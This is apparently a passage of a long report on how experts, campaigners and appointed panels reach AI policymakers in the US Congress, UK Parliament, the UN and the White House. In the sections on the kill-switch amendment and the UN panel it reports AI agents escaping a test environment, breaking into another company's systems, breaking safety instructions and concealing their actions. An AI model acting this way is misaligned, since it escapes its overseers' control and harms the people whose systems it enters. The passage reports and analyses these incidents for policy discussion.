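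Since the early 1970s, House rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. It rarely needs to use this right, because the majority usually invites some of the minority's witnesses after negotiation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) reported that some committees gave the minority a third of the witness places, while others gave it one on each panel. The minority can choose academics, as it did at one House hearing on AI when it invited Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow. The other witnesses included representatives of two technology trade groups.

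An expert's chance of being invited to testify before Congress depends partly on timing and party politics. Ban and colleagues compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Committees invited more people from universities and think tanks when they were exploring a subject. When they were considering a specific bill, they relied more on trade associations, labour unions and membership groups, which could help them judge its likely effects and build a case for it. Committees also invited more university and think-tank witnesses, and fewer federal officials, when the president's party did not control Congress.

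Whether lawmakers seek outside expertise may also depend on Congress having experts of its own. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and emerging technologies. The committees that had relied most on advice from within Congress then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, rather than more to replace the advice they had lost. Perhaps staff who understand a technical subject are better at finding outside experts and more interested in hearing them.

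Parties also choose witnesses for what they will say. In September 2025 a House subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state AI rules. All three Republican witnesses, one from the University of Texas and two from think tanks, argued that it should, according to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Plenty of equally qualified people disagree, so qualifications alone cannot explain the choice. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) reports a related pattern in hearings on abortion and genetically modified organisms. How closely Republican members' arguments matched those of witnesses depended on which party controlled the invitations.

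*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) has the best count of AI witnesses by affiliation. It covers six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses in all.

| Affiliation in Leach's list | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft |
| Academia or research, and technology industry | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus |
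| Formerly technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Academia, with no technology industry link listed | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
| Media industry | 3 | Roger Lynch of Condé Nast |
| State government | 1 | David Scanlan of New Hampshire |

Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites the study as evidence of industry's enormous advantage in congressional testimony. The list of 21 witnesses supports a weaker claim, since only 8 of them (38%) had the technology industry as their sole affiliation. Including everyone with a past or present link to the industry raises the share to 62%, but that counts Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, as industry representatives. In the text, Leach also counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, which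 does not match the list.

Companies were nevertheless far more prominent at the AI hearings than usual, and academics were also more prominent. In the records that Ban and colleagues compiled, corporations supplied about 9% of witnesses, universities and think tanks together 8%, and federal agencies 25%. No federal officials or labour unions testified at the AI hearings.

One subcommittee's hearings may not be typical of Congress. An industry group analysed testimony from 28 AI hearings in 2023 alone, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023). Some later panels had a quite different mix of witnesses. In May 2025, a House subcommittee heard from the AI Now Institute, the R Street Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and a venture capital firm, but from no AI developer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* (2025).

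Testifying does not guarantee that lawmakers will take up a witness's proposals. Bengio and Russell had both signed a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. At the hearing where they testified, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, acknowledged that experts had called for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach connects this to a belief, common among industry witnesses, that nobody can stop AI development. But Blumenthal may have reached his view before any of them spoke, and he may have been forecasting the politics more than rejecting the idea.

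In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators also hosted nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, to take advice on AI. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* describes the one on national security as perhaps the least balanced. Its 21 attendees came mostly from technology and defence organisations, and included two civil society groups and one union. The forum on AI risk drew a wider range of people. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Bengio, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, an investor from Andreessen Horowitz and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Even people who wanted policies very different from those the companies wanted could therefore attend, if the senators invited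 them.

### Lawmakers who advise each other

State lawmakers also get advice on AI from one another. "Frontier AI Legislators", a private group on the messaging app Signal, had nine members from seven states, all Democrats, when Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* described it. Its founder, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, said lawmakers had realised that lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes telling different people different things.

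The members share and adapt the text of bills and compare what lobbyists have told them, so they can check a claim without understanding the technology. If a company calls a requirement unworkable in one state and accepts it in another, they can find out. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, said the group made her less intimidated about working on bills that attract heavy lobbying. Often only one or two people in a statehouse lead on AI, and she described the work as isolating. Axios reported that political committees seeking lighter regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates who supported tougher rules.

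The group appears to have changed at least one bill. While working on the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, Bores and his cosponsor removed a section on outside audits of AI companies, which they thought had become too weak, and saved the subject for another bill. Bores said they did so partly because other members of the group feared the weak version would become the most any state could require. This is better evidence of influence than a click or a meeting, because the bill's own sponsor named a specific change and gave a reason for it. But it is his own account, and he might have dropped the section anyway, since he already disliked it.

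An outside expert cannot join the group, however distinguished, because its members are all elected legislators. But if an expert wins one member's trust, the same wording could reach several statehouses on a colleague's recommendation. It may spread less easily to states where Republicans control the legislature, since the group has no Republican members to recommend it.

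## Campaigners who began without political contacts

ControlAI, a UK-based nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, began asking British parliamentarians for meetings in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Most of the information about the campaign comes from people close to it. A writer called lgonza and a co-author published the most detailed evaluation. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. The evaluators declared this conflict of interest and invited readers to criticise their work.

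### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's staff email lawmakers they have never met and offer a briefing. Usually two of them attend, explain the risk and ask the lawmaker to sign the statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly, and work with the most willing on parliamentary questions, debates and amendments. García Martínez, who leads the parliamentary work, describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* how one parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem. García Martínez has since raised practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

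About three full-time staff worked on UK advocacy and held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

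That rate cannot explain all the signatures. If each of 160 meetings had involved one new lawmaker, the meetings would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so presumably came from people who signed by email or had decided before their meeting. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but the evaluators estimate that these led directly to only five to ten signatures.

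The conversion rate also excludes everyone who ignored the invitation. Neither the evaluators nor García Martínez gives the number of invitations sent, so readers cannot calculate how often cold contact worked. García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026. If ControlAI had approached 500 lawmakers to get them, 28% would have accepted, but if it had approached 1,500, only about 9% would have. Those who accepted were probably more curious or worried about AI than their colleagues, just as the Brazilian mayors who came to hear about tax letters differed from those who stayed away. A lawmaker picked at random would probably have less than a 48.5% chance of signing after a briefing.

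The campaigners also soon stopped being outsiders. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because signing felt risky when nobody else had done it. Support then grew steadily, at about the pace of the briefings, to 40 to 50 people. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less effort. By then ControlAI had the political contacts it had lacked, so the first 40 or 50 signatures, still a considerable number for three people sending emails, are the best evidence of what a group can do without such contacts.

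### How the campaign compares with others

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group. Several of the eight are poor comparisons, since one collected pledges from voters and another from local councillors. Three asked national politicians to back a specific position:

- Zero Hour has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020.
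- The People's Pledge campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union.
- Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaigned from 2005 for a law to cut carbon emissions.

ControlAI's total includes peers and devolved legislators, while the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only members of the House of Commons (MPs). The table therefore counts only MPs, and its monthly rates are calculated from the evaluators' figures.

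| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10 to 20 |

On this measure ControlAI did no better than Zero Hour, and much worse than the other two. The evaluators count 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking them to sign in September 2024. Counting from then would lower its rate further.

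The other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI did not. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already found that 61% of the public favoured a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. The Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and it asked MPs only to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to very little. By contrast, most parliamentarians knew little about extinction from AI. Zero Hour's average also covers a much longer period, which may lower it if campaigns recruit their easiest supporters first.

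The comparison therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the evaluators reached. A small group with an unfamiliar and alarming message recruited MPs about as fast as an established kind of environmental campaign, but it had not matched the Big Ask's result. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and the bill became the Climate Change Act in 2008.

### The "kill switch" amendment

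ControlAI's supporters have taken its concerns into parliamentary debates and draft laws. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one of which was specifically about an international moratorium. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, known as new clause 12 (NC12).

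NC12 would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

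UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives (including George Freeman, a former science minister), one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Sobel mentioned his degree in information systems when the Commons debated the bill on 16 June, but he could propose the clause because he was an MP.

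The minister replied that the bill already dealt with the problem. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he said its powers could be used to make a regulated organisation stop using an AI model and isolate it if a compromised network threatened national security. He encouraged Sobel to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risk. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all. They did not vote on NC12, and the bill passed to the Lords without it.

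In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. ControlAI lists him among its supporters. The government rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. But in October it proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. By 24 November the bill was back in the Commons, where MPs were voting on the Lords' changes, as Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) shows.

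ControlAI might claim some credit for the October amendment, since NC12 would have required regular reports on the causes of AI emergencies. But another amendment debated in June, which would have sent technical information about cyber incidents involving AI to the government's AI Security Institute, was at least as close to the October amendment. Ministers also had a new reason to act after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

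The same bill shows what a better-connected politician could obtain. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted to stop officials sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. The Conservative front bench supported his amendment, which went to a vote and lost by 246 to 162. In October the government said it would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. This partly met his aim, although he may not have caused it. His proposal would also have been far less disruptive than a power to shut down data centres.

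### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a second proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" that could contribute to building it. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the human authorities responsible for it.

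This is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator without government backing. Such bills rarely become law, and their sponsors often use them to draw attention to an issue. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, and that the government said a ban was not the right approach. The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. Mondaq expected it to make little progress after that.

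ControlAI, which had no contacts in Parliament two years earlier, had written a bill that an MP introduced and dozens of lawmakers publicly supported. That is much more than access, but it is not yet influence over the law, because the government has adopted neither of the two proposals that ControlAI helped to write.

Groups other than ControlAI also briefed parliamentarians. An MP opened a December 2025 debate on AI safety by thanking several people for their help, including two from the campaign group PauseAI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). García Martínez also credits outside events, noting that sexualised deepfakes had made AI harms harder to ignore and that some parliamentarians had begun to question whether existing law was adequate. Without these events, the campaign might have gone more slowly.

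### The argument over respectability

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, thinks the campaign's progress shows that other AI policy groups have made a mistake. He argues that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk that it will cause human extinction. A campaign must get their attention, inform them, persuade them and give them something to do. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step because people already want to stay alive.

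Many policy groups, he says, acted as though persuasion were the hard part. They worried about seeming respectable and about the Overton window, the range of ideas that a politician can support without looking extreme. Some experts told ControlAI that lawmakers would not tolerate talk of extinction or binding regulation, and advised it to concentrate on current problems. Parliamentary staff and MPs gave García Martínez similar advice and predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed one.

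Alfour says that people who believe in the extinction risk have not said so plainly because of a fear of sounding extreme, a taste for clever indirect plans and close ties to AI companies. He calls this pattern "the Spectre", though he does not mean a conspiracy. He argues that each alternative project can be defended individually, but that together they meant the public and politicians heard about the risk ten years too late. He also considers it dishonest for policy staff who believe in the risk to leave it out when they talk to politicians, whether or not candour works.

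His critics were unimpressed by the evidence, which was then mainly 112 signatures and the two Lords debates. One counted only 35 MPs among the signatories, about 5% of the Commons. Another 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of AI chatbots, which suggested to this critic that getting MPs to sign something critical of AI was not especially hard. The critic looked up five signatories and found that only one, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The Lords also has limited power and debates several subjects every working day. Another reader argued that campaigners may need only a politician's attention to get support for a vague statement, but must persuade the politician to get support for a law that costs companies a lot of money.

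Alfour replied that his point was narrower. Experts had predicted that lawmakers would refuse to discuss extinction, but the lawmakers had discussed it. He said he wanted a series of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last, starting with signatures. The head of CeSIA, a French group that does similar work, called two Lords debates on superintelligence impressive. Other supporters pointed out that campaigners had previously struggled to win over even one lawmaker.

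Later events weaken some of these criticisms. By May about 46 MPs had signed the statement. More than 70 members of the two Houses also signed the September letter, which supported a ban, a much stronger commitment than the statement's call for regulation. At least some parliamentarians were therefore willing to do more than sign a vague text, although the summer's AI incidents may have persuaded some of them. The critics are still right that no law has followed.

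The evidence supports Alfour's claim that the advice to avoid the word "extinction" was wrong, at least for British parliamentarians from 2024 onwards. It does not show that other groups wasted their time, because nobody has compared their results with ControlAI's for the same spending. Some of their work also helped ControlAI. The critic noted that Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The evidence also does not show that the same approach would have worked ten years earlier, when campaigners could not have pointed to ChatGPT or to a warning signed by the heads of the leading AI companies.

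### Other people's credentials

The ControlAI statement that lawmakers sign opens by saying that "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That warning comes from a short public statement from 2023, which Alfour says is the evidence he shares most often. ControlAI's text then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which it says would compromise national and global security. It ends with a call for the UK to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

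The wording makes the statement less politically risky to sign, though the evaluators rate signing it as a high level of commitment. An MP can support the first sentence without thinking extinction is likely, because it describes what eminent people have said. If a journalist calls the idea absurd, the MP can point to the scientists. The request at the end is for something the government had already promised.

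The company heads may be particularly useful to the campaign because an executive who calls his own product a possible cause of extinction appears to be speaking against his interests. Scientists, by contrast, can be accused of straying beyond their subject, and campaigners of exaggerating. Some critics suspect that the executives' warnings are marketing, and if lawmakers came to agree, the campaign would lose this advantage.

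ControlAI's staff had fewer credentials of this kind to offer. García Martínez trained as an economist and has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy, and some colleagues have technical research experience. These are solid professional qualifications, but they would not by themselves convince a lawmaker that AI could kill everyone. García Martínez believes parliamentarians trust competence more than a confident performance, and advises campaigners to admit when a question falls outside their expertise.

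ControlAI has since added other well-known names to its campaign. It lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, as a supporter and quotes the actor and writer Sir Stephen Fry endorsing its bill. Fry has no credential in AI, but he is famous and widely liked. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, again cites AI researchers, Nobel laureates and company heads to support the claim that superintelligence could cause extinction.

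ControlAI has not reported testing a version of its statement without these credentials, so how much they matter is unknown. In the online experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling a message as the work of an unnamed expert added little or nothing to its persuasiveness. But an MP has to defend a signature in public, and may care much more about being able to cite a Nobel laureate.

Relying on other people's authority also has a drawback, because they can change their emphasis or want something different. Alfour complains that the 2023 statement is getting old and that its signatories have since become less explicit. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for companies to pace AI development. Miotti dismissed this as useless against the threat of extinction and demanded a worldwide ban. ControlAI therefore cites the company heads as authorities on the danger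 but rejects their remedy, so a minister who opposes a ban can quote the same people in reply.

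## Appointment to official advisory bodies

ControlAI cites eminent scientists to give its warnings authority. Governments and international organisations can also appoint such people to official bodies. An appointment can give someone regular access to officials for years, but others decide what the body may study, who joins it and whether to act on its findings.

### The stages of selection

A full selection process has five stages. A government or assembly first creates the body and defines its task in a mandate. Candidates then apply or are nominated. Officials screen them, and a political authority such as a minister or an assembly approves the final names. Once the body has reported, those in power use or ignore its advice.

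Officials screening thousands of CVs will tend to favor credentials because they can compare them quickly. Political approval depends more on whether a candidate is acceptable to whoever can block the appointment. A body's mandate can matter even more than the choice of members, because it determines which questions they may answer.

Many bodies skip some of these stages. For example, a president can choose a task force in private, without inviting applications. The selection of the UN's scientific panel on AI included all of them and has an unusually good public record.

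### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began as a recommendation from another appointed group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, governments promised to create the panel. The General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the record of UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The advisers' proposal was therefore adopted, but Guterres had chosen them and may already have wanted such a panel.

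The panel's task is to produce an annual report assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It has no power to make rules.

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* for its Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence asked for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields" and offered no pay for the three-year term. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call in October 2025, and candidates had a few weeks at most to submit a form and a CV by the 31 October deadline, according to *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Portugal's science funding agency, FCT. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent an employer or a government. But unpaid work is much easier for a professor whose university will spare the time than for a freelance researcher, so institutional standing probably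 helped people to apply.

According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, at most about 1.5% of the candidates.

A candidate's nationality must have affected those odds. The 40 members come from 37 countries, so at least 34 countries have exactly one member. If 200 qualified people applied from one country and five from another, and each country received one seat, an applicant from the first would have had a 0.5% chance and an applicant from the second a 20% chance. A panel of the 40 most cited AI researchers would have had very different members, and governments in much of the world would have had less reason to trust it.

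The UN also looked beyond AI scientists. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members come from academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other, Maria Ressa, is a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression, so her outstanding credential comes from outside AI.

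### The vote in the General Assembly

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 61% of the UN's 193 member states voted in favour, and 72 recorded no position.

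The countries voted only because the United States asked them to. At the same meeting, they filled two seats on another UN body without a vote. The US representative cited national sovereignty and called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

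The objection is weak as a description of the panel's powers, since the panel cannot regulate anything, but it is more reasonable as a prediction. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created the panel, and Spain's representative, speaking for both, told the Assembly that AI requires governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself". A government that opposes international rules on AI, as the Trump administration does, has reason to worry that the panel's scientific findings could be used to argue for them.

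Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without voting against the other 39. A single government's objection had little practical effect at this stage. The officials who screened the applications, and Guterres, who drew up the list, had much more control over who joined.

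### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the panel's appointment. Governments met in Geneva five days later for the first Global Dialogue. The panel warned chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. It also found that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*.

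Ressa said the panel had been deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was less restrained in its next publication, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief released on 21 September about the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. It warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

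The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. This is some evidence that a large, politically balanced group can agree on an alarming message within about two months of an event. However, the members were interpreting something that had already happened, and they might find it much harder to agree on the likelihood of human extinction.

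The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown it was independent of either industry or governments. The preliminary report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. It does not give the amounts or any conditions attached to the money, and it does not declare the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, said this was not evidence of capture, but that the public was being asked to trust the panel without the means to check it.

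In July 2025, the United Nations (2025) circulated a draft of the founding resolution that would have required candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they applied and, if appointed, throughout their terms. But a member can disclose an interest to the UN without the public learning of it. Publishing the disclosures would let outsiders judge complaints such as Ukraine's.

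Spain's role illustrates the concern about governments. Spain helped lead the negotiations over the panel, offered to host its first in-person meeting, and is one of its three government funders. None of this means Spain affected the findings, and a new body with unpaid members has to get its money somewhere. It would still be useful to know how the panel chooses its subjects and whether governments can ask for changes to its text.

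Tucker and colleagues also wanted to see more of the members' disagreements. The report presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member endorses every point. When the members were appointed in February, Britain's representative had urged them to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their procedures. According to Tucker and colleagues, the report does not explain how the panel decides on content without consensus.

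Their last objection is that the panel's claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though the panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel may have had little choice, since developers hold much of the relevant data, but it could have explained how it accounted for the developers' interest in the results.

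The UN sent the report to all 193 member states, far more access than almost any scientist could get alone. Governments have had the report for only five months, so it is too early to look for influence. The panel will probably matter most in countries that cannot test advanced models themselves, because it has less to offer the governments of countries where companies build those models. The United States, which has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers according to the panel, voted against the members' appointment.

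Even if governments start to follow the panel's advice, the selection problem will make it hard to attribute that influence to the appointments. Bengio, for example, was advising governments long before he joined. Researchers could make some progress by comparing the 40 members with candidates who narrowly missed selection, to see whose work officials cite and whose proposals they adopt over the next three years. The researchers would need access to the UN's screening records.

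### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, had no open call for members. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named four serving officials to lead it, and they report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (CNN, 2026). Jay Clayton is the chair and the other three are vice-chairs. The table is based on Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, which describes their careers.

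| Leader | Present post | Earlier posts | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission; US attorney | Engineering and law |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia; chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell | Law |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon | Chief business officer of Uber | Law |
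| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's HR agency | Managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Law |

All four studied law, and Mint mentions no degree in AI or computer science for any of them. Two have been senior executives in technology or venture capital. The selection favored government office, legal training, business experience and the president's trust. Hindustan Times reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

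These people already had influence over AI policy before they joined the task force. Ferguson, for instance, runs an agency that can take companies to court. The task force gives them a way to coordinate, but not everything they go on to do will be because of their seats.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started its 120-day reporting period. Its report should therefore reach Trump by about 12 February 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter says the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around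 their safeguards.

Clayton, the group's chair, has said that it will prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The members could still propose a duty to report breaches, but they are much less likely to propose a licensing system for new models, which would be hard to reconcile with his promise.

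### Who assesses the risks for the White House

The charter lists two people from outside the government as external participants: David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice. Sacks will lead the study of AI risk, one of the most important jobs in the project, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. An external participant may therefore have more effect on the report than some full members. Rice's standing comes from diplomacy and national security, and no comparable task for her has become public.

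The task force commissioned the risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold reported that it will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- the control and accountability of AI models.

The council's first 13 members came from industry. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google (Sriram, 2026, *Trump appoints Nvidia and Meta CEOs to AI advisory council*). Sacks was to co-chair the council with Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The American Institute of Physics observed that the new members seemed more narrowly focused on developing technology than earlier members.

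The White House said in March that it would appoint more members to the council, which can have up to 24. Business leaders may also know things about AI systems that few academics do. But if the members named in March help write the study, people with large stakes in Meta, Nvidia and Google will advise the government on how to hold AI companies accountable. People who fear regulatory capture worry about this conflict of interest.

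The choice of people also affects which side of the administration frames the problem. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of new regulation and of anything that might slow development. The two sceptics now hold two of the positions that matter most to the outcome. Sacks leads the risk study, and Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, which will consider how companies should warn the government about breaches.

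The division is not simple, however. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reported that Bessent has also called warnings about existential risk from AI alarmist and said the companies must take responsibility. Kupor told Curi that people in Washington had different views but that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win.

Consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations have no known seats on the task force. Trump said only that it would coordinate the government's engagement with them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote the draft AI bill of June 2026, also questioned the project, saying it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another Democratic member, asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

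Unlike the UN panel, the task force can act before it reports. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates for some of the companies' commitments, including a 31 December deadline for hiring an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A scientist on the UN panel could recommend such a deadline but would have to persuade a government or company to adopt it.

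### The UK Taskforce's advisory board

In 2023 the British government took a different approach and appointed well-known AI researchers alongside officials. It had announced a taskforce on AI that April, with £100 million in funding, to carry out safety research and advise ministers. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became its chair in June. By September it had a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and an external advisory board. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* lists the seven appointments:

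- Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner
- Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had run a team at OpenAI
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the coming AI Safety Summit.

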